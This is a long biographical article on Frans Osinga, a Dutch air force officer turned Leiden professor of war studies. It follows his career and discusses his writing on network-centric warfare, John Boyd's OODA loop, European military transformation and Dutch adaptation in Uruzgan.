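# Frans Osinga: from Royal Netherlands Air Force officer to professor of war studies

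## Pilot, staff officer and research fellow, 1982–2007

Frans Osinga (born 1963) is Professor of War Studies at Leiden University and a retired air commodore, a one-star general's rank, in the Royal Netherlands Air Force. He flew fighters for eight years before he turned to teaching and research. Students of strategy know him for his work on John Boyd, the American fighter pilot and theorist who devised the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how people and organisations behave in conflict. His latest work on Boyd, Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), puts Boyd's recorded lectures into print. Dutch radio and television audiences know Osinga as a commentator on the war in Ukraine. Leiden University calls him "one of Europe's leading strategic theorists" on its staff page, *Frans Osinga*.

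War studies (in Dutch, *krijgswetenschappen*) is the academic study of war and warfare, from political decisions down to tactics. It draws on history, law, political science, sociology and psychology, among other disciplines. In *Oorlog en het Schild van Athena*, his inaugural lecture at Leiden, Osinga (2019) distinguished it from polemology, which studies the causes of war in order to prevent it and was mostly how Dutch universities approached the subject from the 1960s. One practical use of war studies, according to Van Putten (2019), writing for the university, is explaining why peace missions succeed or fail.

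War studies is a small field in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *Frans Osinga appointed as Professor by special appointment* (2019), and the same few institutions recur in Osinga's career. The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) educates officers and has a Faculty of Military Sciences in Breda. The Royal Netherlands Association for the Promotion of War Studies (KVBK), founded in 1865, publishes the journal *Militaire Spectator* and endowed his first Leiden chair. Clingendael, in The Hague, is a research institute for international relations. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), of which he is now a member, advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy and defence.

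### Training, flying and the staff college

Osinga entered the Royal Military Academy in 1982 and finished the officer course in 1985. In a 2023 Leiden University interview, *Retirement is not an option for ‘an old warhorse’ like Osinga*, he recalled wanting to be a general and an F-16 pilot since his first year of secondary school. By his account, about 2,000 men tried to become fighter pilots in his day and six succeeded. He completed his flying training in the United States in 1986 and flew operationally until 1994, first on the NF-5, a light fighter, and then on the F-16. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), where he later had a liaison post, says in a short biography, *Air Commodore Dr. Frans Osinga*, that he was also an F-16 instructor, but it doesn't name his squadrons.

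He then held staff jobs at air force headquarters, but neither the centre nor the biographical note in the lecture booklet gives their dates. In 1996 he took the higher staff course at the Instituut Defensie Leergangen, the Dutch staff college, and in 1997 he began to teach air power doctrine there. He spent 1998–99 studying strategy and military history at the School of Advanced Airpower Studies, part of the US Air Force's Air University in Alabama. He then returned to the staff college for another year, teaching strategy as well as air power. At some point he also ran the college's Air Power and Strategy Department.

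The year in Alabama probably mattered a good deal. Dutch officer education had no academic programme centred on war and warfare until 2010, as Osinga noted with some surprise in his lecture. An officer of his generation who wanted a formal education in strategy had little choice but to look elsewhere. Osinga found his first at an American air force school and then at a civilian institute.

### Clingendael and the attacks of 2001

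That institute was Clingendael, where he became the Ministry of Defence's research fellow and began a doctorate on Boyd. The author's note in his 2003 articles puts the start in 2000, without a month. The biographies from Leiden and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre leave out his promotion dates, but he was a lieutenant-colonel in the summer of 2003 and still one in January 2004. Zenpundit's *Osinga Roundtable on Science, Strategy and War*, a 2008 online discussion of his Boyd book, introduced him as a colonel, so he reached that rank between January 2004 and 2008. He signed *De strategische pauze voorbij* (2011) as a commodore.

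Osinga was at Clingendael when terrorists attacked the United States on 11 September 2001 and when American forces invaded Iraq in 2003. He said in the Leiden University interview that these events forced him to widen his frame of reference very quickly, because knowledge of military aviation was no longer enough to answer the questions people were asking. Some of the questions came from journalists, and he made his first media appearances at this time.

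His publication list largely supports this account. Within months of the September 2001 attacks, he had written an article in *Internationale Spectator*, Clingendael's journal, on whether existing concepts were still adequate for a "new total war", and had produced a volume on terrorism and counterterrorism with four colleagues. A chapter on asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side avoids its opponent's strengths, followed in 2002. But his research had begun to widen a little earlier than his account suggests. In May 2001 he and two Clingendael colleagues, Kees Homan and Bert Kreemers, published a newspaper article arguing that the European Union was taking the wrong approach to defence, and the three also wrote a book that year on the EU's military condition. He continued to publish on air power throughout the fellowship.

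### Network-centric warfare

Apart from his doctorate, Osinga's most substantial writing in these years was a series in *Militaire Spectator* on network-centric warfare, the idea that linking sensors, commanders and weapons by data networks gives a decisive advantage. Arthur Cebrowski, an American admiral, and John Garstka had launched the concept, and by 2003 it was guiding Pentagon planning. *Netwerkend de oorlog in?* (roughly, "Networking into war?"), in the July/August 2003 issue, opened with a practical reason for Dutch officers to care. NATO's leaders had just decided at Prague to set up a Response Force of 20,000 troops. The press had covered the force, he wrote, but had missed that European militaries would also need to go through the transformation that American forces had been through since the Gulf War of 1991.

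He explained the concept as three "grids" laid over the battlefield. The information grid consists of satellites, data links, computers and command centres; it is permanent, and nothing else works without it. Commanders put together a sensor grid of radar aircraft, drones, satellites and ground teams, often for a single mission. The shooter grid consists of the available weapons from any of the services, and the one that best suits a given target is used.

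The claim is that good connections let units share information, which gives them all the same picture of the situation. If they also understand what their commander wants, they can coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which the American literature calls self-synchronisation. This should speed up decisions, let a smaller force have a larger effect, and allow units to concentrate their fire without gathering in one place.

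Much of the inspiration came from business. Proponents liked to cite Metcalfe's law, which holds that the power of a network grows with the square of the number of its nodes, because *n* nodes allow *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. Ten units have 45 possible links and twenty have 190. In Osinga's own example, a network of howitzers, F-16s without data links and small tactical drones has a shorter reach, and can deal with fewer kinds of target, than one of rocket artillery, F-16s with data links, Predator drones and radar aircraft. On this view, a ministry buying weapons should ask first what a system adds to the network, and only then how well it performs by itself.

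Much of this first article closely follows the Pentagon's report to Congress, often in the original English, and is best read as an account of American hopes. Osinga seems to have seen it that way too, since near the end he wrote of a mixture of doctrinal certainty and hope.

### The revolution behind it

The second article in Osinga's *Netwerkend de oorlog in?*, from September 2003, covered the history of network-centric warfare, which he saw as the completion of a revolution in military affairs (RMA). An RMA is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine that makes a leading military's core strengths obsolete or irrelevant, or creates new ones. Osinga quoted Andrew Marshall of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, whose definition required organisational and operational change as well as new technology. In the 1990s, the usual candidate for an RMA was the combination of precision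 weapons, stealth aircraft, sensors and computers that the United States had demonstrated against Iraq in 1991. Osinga deliberately did not address whether a revolution had really occurred.

He was interested in how the belief in one turned into doctrine, a process to which frustration contributed as much as success. In 1991 American satellites often detected the launch of Iraqi Scud missiles, but the location could take up to fourteen hours to reach the units hunting the launchers. The American services spent the following decade experimenting with ways to shorten that delay. There were also political reasons. After eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, a style of war that promised few casualties became very attractive to governments using force for less than vital interests.

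In the third part of *Netwerkend de oorlog in?*, Osinga (2004) addressed critics of the concept. They accused it of technological fetishism and expected any advantage to be brief, because the underlying technology was commercial and rivals could buy it. They argued that a poorly equipped ally could slow the whole network down. Sensors that worked over the Iraqi desert would detect much less in cities and forests, and opponents would adapt by dispersing, digging in or hiding among civilians. Two Chinese colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, had gone further in *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999) and suggested fighting the West outside the military sphere, through finance, trade or the media.

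He drew a good answer to the first charge from history. In 1940 France had better individual tanks than Germany, but the German army had rebuilt its doctrine around the tank while the French used it to support infantry. Both Britain and Germany had radar during the Battle of Britain, but only Britain had built it into a working air defence system. He argued that network-centric warfare was an attempt at this kind of integration, so people who attacked it as gadgetry had missed the point.

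The argument about adaptation is harder to answer, and Osinga conceded much of it. He accepted that the concept loses value if an opponent turns a conventional war into an unconventional one. But he replied that the historian Paul Kennedy and others were asking too much of armed forces. Counterterrorism is only partly a military task, he argued, and Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq had all still called for fairly conventional operations. This is a fair defence of keeping conventional forces, but it does not show how much the network helps in unconventional war. Osinga also judged that the guerrilla tactics of the Iraqi Fedayeen, irregular fighters loyal to Saddam Hussein, had been only a nuisance in 2003. That was reasonable for the invasion itself, but the insurgency that followed lasted for years.

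He was more damaging to the concept when he turned to the evidence. Its proponents had no measures that could show whether better networking led to shared awareness, or whether shared awareness led to more successful missions, so every link in the chain was still an assumption. The campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq had meanwhile produced some awkward facts:

- The whole operation in Afghanistan had at most eight Predator drones to draw on, of which one to three could fly at a time.
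- In November 2001 some senior Al Qaeda and Taliban members got away while American command centres disagreed about the quality of live video and about who could approve the strike.
- In Iraq, lower-level units of the US Army and Marines often could not connect to the digital networks that higher headquarters were using.

He nevertheless viewed network-centric warfare favourably. He thought it remained a potentially very interesting development with important problems to solve, provided one accepted that every military innovation is useful only for a time and under certain conditions.

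### Europe's lag and the posting to Norfolk

The series reflected a worry about Europe. In April 2003 Osinga, Homan and Rob de Wijk, another Dutch defence analyst, had stated in the headline of a newspaper article that NATO could no longer keep up with America. Osinga had already offered the fighting in Afghanistan as a model for the new Response Force in the January 2003 issue of Internationale Spectator.

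European forces lagged behind the Americans, and Osinga wrote that they would have to modernise drastically to keep fighting alongside them. Buying compatible radios would not be enough, because units also had to interpret the data on the network in the same way. He also saw a lag in military thinking. European aircraft took part in the air operations over the former Yugoslavia, but Osinga observed that the debate about how bombing might force a government to change course was almost exclusively American, while European military thinkers were mostly discussing peacekeeping.

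Osinga drew on a study by Hans-Christian Hagman for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Hagman held that Western Europe could handle almost any crisis with an older and cheaper way of fighting if it accepted more risk to its troops and if speed was not critical. Osinga doubted that Europe still had this option. He argued that Western publics had come to expect short wars with few casualties on either side since 1991, and that a campaign that did not meet this expectation would lose its legitimacy. His argument depends on future wars resembling the interventions of 1990 to 2003, the period he explicitly used as his guide.

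He promised a fourth article, on the American lessons from Afghanistan and Iraq and their consequences for Europe, but it did not appear in the journal that year. *Alfabetisch register op de 173ste jaargang*, Militaire Spectator's index to the 2004 volume, lists only the third part under his name, and Leiden's list of his publications does not include a fourth. He returned to the subject in 2005 with a book chapter on the "new European capability gap".

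He received his doctorate from Leiden in January 2005. From that year until 2007 he was liaison officer for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Kalkar, Germany, and served in Norfolk, Virginia, at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters responsible for modernising the alliance's forces. He wrote for the centre's journal in 2005 and 2007. The second article was about air power for expeditionary operations, the kind for which NATO had created its Response Force.

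## The Leiden doctorate on John Boyd and the book it became, 2005–2008

Osinga defended his thesis, *Science, Strategy and War*, at Leiden on 11 January 2005 and received a doctorate in political science. A. van Staden supervised the thesis with Rob de Wijk, the co-supervisor, with whom Osinga had written about NATO during the Clingendael fellowship. The committee consisted of Grant Hammond, one of Boyd's American biographers, G. Ooms, an engineer, and J.J.C. Voorhoeve, a former Dutch defence minister. Eburon, in Delft, published the thesis.

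Routledge then published the dissertation as *Science, Strategy and War*, in a series edited by the strategists Colin Gray and Williamson Murray. The publisher dates the book to 2007, while Leiden's publication list has 2006. A release in late 2006 with a 2007 copyright date would explain the difference. An Italian edition followed in 2012 and an Estonian one in 2013.

In his review of *Science, Strategy and War*, Chet Richards called the book a "distilled version" of the thesis that a general reader could follow. Its only equations are Boyd's, though it has 32 pages of notes. When bloggers discussed the book in 2008, Osinga also gave them access to the thesis, and Zenpundit recommended the thesis to anyone who wanted to explore Boyd's sources further.

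### A fighter pilot who left slides

Boyd (1927–1997) flew fighters in the Korean War and retired from the US Air Force as a colonel. He first became known for a mathematical model called Energy-Maneuverability, which compares aircraft by how quickly they can gain or lose energy. Its basic quantity is thrust minus drag, multiplied by speed and divided by weight. The model strongly influenced the design of the F-16, which Osinga later flew.

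In the mid-1970s the model's diagrams wrongly suggested a close contest between two prototypes, the YF-16 and the YF-17. The YF-16 proved far better in the air, which Boyd attributed to how fast it could switch from one manoeuvre to another. In a 1975 briefing he generalised this, arguing that someone who changes faster than an opponent can follow becomes unpredictable, and the opponent starts reacting to situations that have already passed. In the same slides he proposed this as a new conception "for Waging War". He spent most of the next twenty years trying to justify extending the idea from a fly-off between two aircraft to war in general.

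Boyd wrote only one short essay, "Destruction and Creation" (1976). The rest of his theory is in a set of briefings called *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. The longest, "Patterns of Conflict", grew to 195 slides on the history of land warfare, and others covered command and, more generally, strategy. He gave more than 1,500 briefings, by Hammond's count in the foreword to Brown and Osinga. For years he refused to hand out copies beforehand, and Richards remembered the rule as "whole brief or no brief".

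Readers had to rely on Boyd's cryptic slides and other people's summaries. Osinga, who as far as Richards knew had never heard Boyd speak, went to Boyd's library and read the books and the notes in their margins.

### What the popular loop leaves out

In the popular version of the OODA loop, both sides cycle through the four steps, and the faster one changes the situation before the slower one has finished responding. Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two of his opponent's. In 1996 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted this reading in *Joint Vision 2010*, promising "OODA-loop dominance".

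Osinga's book set out to correct the reading of Boyd's loop as a simple circle. He made the case again in a 2013 article in *Contemporary Security Policy* and in a chapter for Olsen's *Airpower Reborn* (2015), which he shortened into the introduction to Brown and Osinga. He wrote there that Boyd never drew the simple circle, though Richards recalled that Boyd had often briefed the loop as four steps in order and was himself to blame for the confusion.

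Osinga accepts that speed matters, but objects that people have mistaken this one variable for Boyd's whole theory. An opponent can learn a constant fast rhythm, so a force should vary its pace and have several different actions to choose from. It must also be able to act on good information, or the information is useless. If it reacts quickly but is still constantly surprised, it has not learned anything.

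Boyd drew the loop once, in 1995, for a briefing of five slides. The drawing works as follows:

1. **Observation** takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of earlier actions.
2. **Orientation** turns the observations into a picture of what is going on. Five things interact here: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and analysis and synthesis, meaning the habit of taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces.
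3. **Decision** carries the label "hypothesis". It is a guess that a certain action will work.
4. **Action** carries the label "test", because it shows whether the guess was right.
5. **Feedback** returns to observation from the decision, from the action and from the way the environment responds.

Two more arrows leave orientation, both marked "implicit guidance and control". One goes straight to action, skipping the decision. A trained pilot who sees an enemy turning in behind him breaks away without weighing options, and a unit that has trained together can similarly act without waiting for orders. The other arrow goes back to observation, because people's expectations affect where they look and what they notice. A mistake in orientation therefore affects all the other stages. Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, the German military term for the main point of effort.

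Suppose Red is defending a river with a bridge in the north and a ford in the south. Red needs ten minutes to go round the loop and Blue needs thirty, so in an hour Red goes round six times and Blue twice. Red's officers learned in their last war that attacks follow roads, so they expect one at the bridge, and Blue sends smoke and a few vehicles there. Red moves one reserve company north after ten minutes, a second after twenty, and its last after thirty. It also sends its drones north, so nearly every new report is about the bridge and seems to confirm that the attack will come there. Blue uses its first loop to test whether Red will fall for the feint. Seeing that Red has, Blue uses its second to cross the ford against a single platoon.

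Red would have gained more from considering a second hypothesis than from completing a seventh loop. If its officers had asked what a feint would look like, they might have kept one drone over the ford. But if Blue had needed three hours for each loop, Red would have had time to notice that no serious attack on the bridge ever came. Osinga's argument limits the popular version more than it refutes it, because the faster side still has the advantage if both read the situation equally well.

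Osinga also held that going round the OODA loop quickly matters mainly in tactics, the lowest level of war. Near the end of "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd listed what to do at each level. In tactics, a force should go round the loop faster and less predictably than its opponent. In a campaign, it should keep creating differences between what the enemy expects and what he faces. In strategy, it should break the moral, mental and physical ties that hold the enemy together, and in grand strategy it should also win over the uncommitted. Boyd's overall strategic aim was to reduce the adversary's capacity to adapt while improving one's own, and Osinga took adaptation to be the real subject of the whole *Discourse*.

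Richards challenged one piece of evidence for this. Osinga had written that Boyd's phrase about looping "more inconspicuously, more quickly and with more irregularity" refers only to tactics, but Richards placed it one level higher. The phrase appears under "Tactics" on two of the slides in Brown and Osinga, which supports Osinga's reading, though Boyd revised his slides constantly and Richards may have had another version. On the same slides, the entry for campaigns begins with operating inside the adversary's loops, so Richards was right that the loop also applies above the tactical level.

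J. P. Storr, a British officer, had made a more basic objection in 2001. He argued that there are no OODA loops because real headquarters run many decision processes at once. Osinga pointed to a slide on which Boyd gave each level its own cycle, with faster cycles at lower levels working inside slower ones above. Boyd had clearly thought of the problem, but he did not test the loop against cases that might have disproved it, a criticism Osinga reports and largely accepts.

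### Gödel, Heisenberg and the "first postmodern strategist"

Osinga's other main claim was that Boyd's reading in science and philosophy shaped the theory at least as much as military history did. He gave two of the book's seven chapters to that reading.

"Destruction and Creation" combines three ideas:

- Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with workable rules and enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.
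- Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle puts a limit on how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. The product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a constant of nature.
- Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases.

Boyd concluded that nobody can determine the character of a system from within it, and that trying to do so produces confusion and disorder. A staff that checks new reports only against its existing plan will lose track of the facts. It has to take apart its old understanding of the situation and build a new one from the pieces. Boyd's favourite illustration was a snowmobile assembled from skis, an outboard motor, handlebars and rubber treads.

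Boyd drew his account of how knowledge grows from the philosophers of science. He took the idea of learning by guess and test from Karl Popper, and it reappears in the labels on the 1995 drawing. He learned from Thomas Kuhn to look for mismatches between a theory and the world. Michael Polanyi argued that reality is too large for any one researcher to grasp, and Boyd similarly wanted people with different backgrounds to look at a situation together. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy described living things as open systems, which survive by exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings. Boyd applied this to strategy, reasoning that an enemy cut off from information, allies and his own units will decay as a closed system does.

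In Osinga's reading, this leads to a view of war as a clash between complex adaptive systems. Such systems, which include markets and ecosystems, have many members that keep learning from and reacting to one another. Richards thought this had large implications, because Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, and nearly every strategist after him had treated war as a clash of wills.

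There is good evidence that science influenced Boyd. He listed scientific authors in his bibliographies, quoted some of them on his slides and wrote in the margins of their books. His 1975 briefing on air combat already cites Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law of thermodynamics. The briefing also shows that science was not his only source, since the idea of rapid switching came from the fly-off and physics helped him generalise it. Osinga lists Boyd's flying, his aircraft design, his part in the military reform movement and his reading of history alongside the science in *Completing the Loop*, the book's last chapter.

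The case is weaker for complexity theory. Boyd completed the main *Discourse* in 1987, and several of the books on complexity that Osinga cites, including Murray Gell-Mann's *The Quark and the Jaguar*, came out in the 1990s. They could have influenced the 1995 briefing, which mentions self-organisation and emergence, but not the original argument of "Patterns of Conflict". In Brown and Osinga, Osinga also explains the theory with management articles from 1999, two years after Boyd's death. Richards, who was there when Boyd made many of the charts, noted that Boyd rarely used the word "system". Osinga seems to have developed much of this vocabulary himself from ideas that Boyd reached late.

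Osinga called Boyd the first postmodern strategist because he put uncertainty, thinking and the problem of knowledge at the centre of strategy. The label fits only loosely. Uncertainty was not new to strategy, and Osinga himself cites Alan Beyerchen's 1992 argument that Clausewitz already understood war as unpredictable and nonlinear. Boyd also wanted mental pictures to match the world and told people to test them, which puts him closer to Popper than to philosophers who doubt that there is one reality to match. There is much better support for the narrower claim that Boyd was the first to bring the philosophy of science of the 1960s and 1970s into strategic theory.

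*Reading :: Conceptual Spiral* (Spinuzzi, 2015) reports a common criticism that Boyd was a self-taught reader who lacked the rigour of any one discipline. James Hasik went further in the 2013 issue of *Contemporary Security Policy* that also carried Osinga's article, objecting to argument by analogy and "pseudoscience". Osinga replied that Heisenberg, Gell-Mann and the economist Kenneth Arrow had also carried ideas across disciplines, which makes Boyd's practice respectable. Boyd's advice to look beyond one's own plan is sensible for more ordinary reasons, but Gödel's theorems are about formal systems and Heisenberg's principle is about particles, and neither has any consequence for a headquarters.

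### Reviews and the 2008 roundtable

Richards told anyone interested in how to win to stop reading and order the book. He mainly complained that Osinga quoted so much from the slides that it was sometimes hard to tell Boyd from Osinga, and he would have liked more of Osinga.

Frank Hoffman, a former Marine officer, was just as warm about the book in *Unlocking the Keys to Victory* (Small Wars Journal, 2008). He had dozed through Boyd's briefing in 1983, and his boss had made him sit through it again the next day. He called the book a "long overdue corrective" for people who thought Boyd simplistic. He also agreed with its treatment of network-centric warfare, which Osinga had covered in articles in 2003 and 2004. Osinga thought Boyd would have liked the emphasis on agility but not the faith in technology.

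In the comments, Gian Gentile asked why anyone should count Boyd among the great thinkers on war if he never wrote his thoughts down in sentences and paragraphs. He suspected that Boyd appealed to people because he offered a simple process they could use to support their own supposedly revolutionary ideas.

Sceptics had more space in the online roundtable on the blog Chicago Boyz. In his review there, Wilf Owen, editor of *Asian Military Review*, called the book real scholarship about a man who did not deserve it. He conceded that Boyd was influential but added, "Influential does not mean good." He objected that Boyd had relied on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, whose history other scholars had discredited, and had selected evidence to support what he already believed. He also noted that Osinga's text mentions T. E. Lawrence 37 times but never General Allenby, under whom Lawrence served.

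Owen also wrote that Osinga took Boyd's importance for granted, which is unfair because the book's first chapter has a section headed "Deeply Flawed". One commenter said Owen had dismissed Boyd's ideas without saying what was wrong with them, and found only one quotation from Liddell Hart in all the slides. Another asked what useful advice Boyd could have given Douglas Haig, the British commander on the Western Front, in 1916, and nobody in the exchange had a good reply. If Boyd could have offered none, his theory may work only for armies already trained to fight in his way.

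Other contributors were more interested in the book's method. Mark Safranski, in Zenpundit's *My Review of Science, Strategy and War*, described it as "intellectual archaeology" and listed topics it left for other writers, including a detailed account of Boyd's influence on the 1991 Gulf War. Zenpundit's *Osinga Roundtable at Chicago Boyz Continues* quotes Osinga's concession in the book that to some extent Boyd offered "only a synthesis" of existing theories.

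Osinga, by then an associate professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, replied on Zenpundit that Boyd's work "must rank among the few general theories of war". He admitted that it was biased and unfinished, and that anyone looking in it for instructions on planning a campaign would struggle. He valued it as a guide to the kind of thinking that strategy requires, writing that "Boyd made me think". His later judgement, in Brown and Osinga, is more modest. He borrows Colin Gray's term and calls the *Discourse* a "partial theory" with some elements of a general one, since it contains little about nuclear, naval or air warfare.

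The participants turned the exchange into a book, *The John Boyd Roundtable*, which Chicago Boyz's *NEW BOOK* announced. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Airpower Reborn* described Osinga's study as the only academic treatment of Boyd, whose ideas still had little standing in strategic studies.

### The German generals

The most serious later attack on Boyd came from Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021). Robinson argued that Boyd based his case for manoeuvre warfare, which aims to disrupt an enemy instead of wearing him down, on the accounts of Liddell Hart and German generals of the Second World War. According to Exisle Publishing's *The Blind Strategist*, the German veterans had fabricated evidence to cover up what they had taken part in. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, Robinson also accused Boyd of refusing to change the theory when clear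 evidence of the deception emerged. The reviewer found both strengths and weaknesses in the book.

Ian Brown, later Osinga's co-author, replied that Robinson had used the literature on Boyd selectively and had used none of the Boyd material in the Marine Corps archives. He argued that an accusation about Boyd's motives needed substantial new evidence. This is a fair answer on the question of dishonesty, but it does not show that the generals were reliable.

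Some of what Osinga says about command depends on German memoirs, though his account of the loop and of Boyd's scientific reading does not. In "Patterns of Conflict" Boyd argued that officers with the same training and outlook can give their subordinates wide freedom without losing coherence, and on the slide he quoted Günther Blumentritt, a Wehrmacht general, as his authority. Osinga also traces Boyd's ideas on command to other sources, among them van Creveld's *Command in War* and studies of Japanese management, so the argument could be made without Blumentritt. Removing the German memoirs would weaken the slides on Blitzkrieg more. Osinga had also conceded that Boyd picked his historical cases to suit patterns he had first seen in air combat.

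## Professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy and editor of books on modern war, 2007–2020

By 2008 Osinga was an associate professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. In 2010 he became its professor of military operational sciences and head of its war studies department, and he held both posts until 2023. His English biographies translate these titles differently, and in 2017 JAPCC listed him as Chair in War Studies and head of the Military Operational Art and Science Section. He was also vice-chairman of the KVBK, the war studies association, from 2011 to 2019.

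The academy started its bachelor's degree in war studies in the year Osinga took over the department, and added a master's in military strategic studies in 2013. It isn't clear how much of this was his work. As head of department he presumably had a large say in the master's, but he described no role in creating either degree when he mentioned them in his inaugural lecture at Leiden. He taught bachelor's and master's students in Breda, on subjects such as military strategy, innovation and defence policy.

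Besides the four edited books discussed below, Leiden University lists volumes that Osinga co-edited on the wars in Lebanon and Afghanistan (2009), the attacks of 11 September 2001 (2011), cyber warfare (2012), military exit strategies (2015) and non-kinetic instruments, which influence an opponent without physical force (2017).

### How far Europe followed America

Military transformation was the American reform programme of the 1990s and 2000s, built on networks, precision weapons and forces that could go abroad at short notice. NATO adopted the idea at its Prague summit in 2002. Osinga knew the programme first-hand from his posting to Norfolk. He then studied how far European armed forces had adopted it, working with Terry Terriff, who held a chair in American security policy at the University of Calgary, and Theo Farrell, Professor of War in the Modern World at King's College London.

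Terriff, Osinga and Farrell (2010) compared Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland with the United States in *A Transformation Gap?*. They found that the Europeans lagged behind, as expected, because they could not match American spending on new military technology. But they also found "enormous variation" in how far and how fast the European militaries had changed. Allies with such different equipment and methods may struggle to fight together, with or without the Americans.

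Osinga wrote the historical chapter and co-wrote the conclusion with Terriff. In *The rise of military transformation*, Osinga (2010) traced the programme to the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 39 days before a ground campaign of only four. Some of his figures help explain why the war made such an impression. A typical attack by ordinary aircraft took 38 planes, eight of which dropped bombs, to hit three targets, while 20 stealth aircraft could hit 37.

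American air planners concluded that they no longer had to defeat an army at the front before attacking the government behind it. John Warden, one of the designers of the 1991 air campaign, and his assistant Dave Deptula argued for striking leaders, communications and infrastructure simultaneously to paralyse the whole country. The wars in the former Yugoslavia then posed a harder problem for American planners, who knew how to destroy an armoured force in the desert but knew much less about how to make a leader like Slobodan Milošević give in during a limited conflict.

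Effects-based operations came out of this debate. Planners start from the political or military effect they want and work back to the action that will produce it, which does not have to be destructive. For instance, cutting the electricity supply to an air defence radar may be enough to shut it down for one night. The approach requires detailed, current knowledge of how an opponent's systems depend on one another, so its supporters thought it needed network-centric warfare.

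Osinga reported that American forces took twenty minutes on average to respond to a new target in Afghanistan in 2001, and about twelve minutes to destroy a confirmed target in Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration regarded such results as vindication. Osinga wrote more cautiously that a revolution seemed confirmed, "or at least such a narrative was plausible". But his account of Iraq stops at the invasion and omits the facts he had collected in 2004 about units that could not connect to the network. The chapter explains well why Washington believed in transformation, but provides much weaker evidence that this belief was correct.

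He was more critical of NATO. The Kosovo campaign of 1999 had shown how much the alliance depended on American aircraft and command facilities, and NATO responded that year with a list of 58 shortfalls. The list led to little improvement. Osinga thought the real obstacle was that most European forces were still organised to defend their own territory and could deploy only a fraction of their troops, though many people blamed the cost. At Prague the alliance set fewer goals, this time with figures and deadlines.

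NATO also changed the American ideas as it adopted them. European forces were reluctant to put networks at the centre of how they fought, for financial and operational reasons, so NATO settled for "network-enabled" forces. It broadened effects-based operations to include political, economic and civil measures, most of which it did not control. Osinga suspected that the result might be just another acronym for "proper (grand) strategy making".

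Osinga wrote the book's chapter on the Netherlands, "Innovating on a shrinking playing field", with Rob de Wijk, his former co-supervisor. *Survival* called the book a "valuable and substantive, if somewhat sobering stocktaking" of the alliance's progress, and David Anderson wrote in *Military Review* that its research was "beyond reproach". Stanford University Press chose these lines to promote the book, so they may leave out the reviewers' criticisms.

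### Learning under fire in Uruzgan

In 2013 Farrell, Osinga and Russell edited a book on military adaptation, the changes armed forces make to their tactics, equipment or organisation during a war because of what they meet there. Unlike a transformation, which ministries plan in advance, adaptation often begins with the units doing the fighting. James Russell, the new co-editor, was an associate professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California.

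NATO had taken charge of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in 2003 and saw its mission mainly as stabilisation and reconstruction. Farrell (2013), in *Introduction*, asked how governments and armed forces responded when the insurgency proved far more capable than they had expected. *Military Adaptation in Afghanistan* covers American, British, Canadian, Danish, Dutch and German forces, as well as the Afghan army and the Taliban. All the ISAF forces adapted to some extent, by supporting civilian development, working more closely with Afghan troops and using force with more restraint. Including the Taliban was a good decision, because an army that learns a great deal can still fall behind an enemy that learns faster.

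Osinga and Russell wrote the conclusion. Frank Hoffman, who had also praised Osinga's book on Boyd, called the volume "the rarest of breeds, an integrated anthology" whose contributors consistently applied one framework.

Osinga co-wrote the Dutch case, *Soft power, the hard way* (Kitzen, Rietjens and Osinga, 2013), which follows the Dutch task force in the southern province of Uruzgan from August 2006 to August 2010. It draws on the task force's campaign plans, official evaluations, interviews with commanders and Martijn Kitzen's field notes from the province.

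The government in The Hague presented the mission as reconstruction. It avoided the word "counterinsurgency" because it thought the term sounded too aggressive and would reduce public support, but the commanders assumed from the start that they would be fighting a counterinsurgency. The task force arrived without a campaign plan, and its staff wrote one during the first months. This Master Plan listed 23 effects to achieve across the whole province within two years, and the task force missed most of them. After Parliament extended the mission to 2010, a second plan openly described it as counterinsurgency and confined it to three areas around the towns of Tirin Kot, Chora and Deh Rawud. The smaller area was more realistic, but the new plan listed 91 desired effects, so it was probably no simpler to carry out.

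Troop numbers were a constant difficulty. The original strategy assumed about 1,000 troops. Military planners wanted considerably more, but Parliament would accept a permanent deployment of no more than 1,400. Fewer than 600 of these belonged to the battle group, which did most of the patrolling, and about 60 belonged to the reconstruction team.

The chapter is most revealing about intelligence. Before the troops arrived, the Dutch embassy in Kabul had hired an Afghan organisation to study the province's tribes and feuds. The research showed that the governor, Jan Mohammed Khan, had favoured his own small subtribe and fought its rivals, whom he labelled "Taliban", which drove many of them to the real Taliban. The Dutch successfully lobbied for his replacement. Yet the task force's intelligence section kept collecting information almost entirely about the enemy and left most of the research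 unused. Kitzen and his co-authors do not mention Boyd here, but in his terms the staff had a problem of orientation, because it had the observations it needed but did not see their importance.

A civilian tribal adviser and a battle changed this. In June 2007 between 500 and 1,500 Taliban attacked Chora, where the Dutch had about sixty soldiers. Reinforcements and dozens of air strikes drove the attackers back, and militias from two local subtribes fought on the Dutch side because the adviser and the reconstruction team had already built relations with them. Kitzen and colleagues call the battle an "adaptive moment" because it showed sceptical officers how knowledge of local society could help them. They also write that it won over the local population, but this is difficult to assess because they estimate the Taliban's casualties at two to three hundred and give no figure for civilians.

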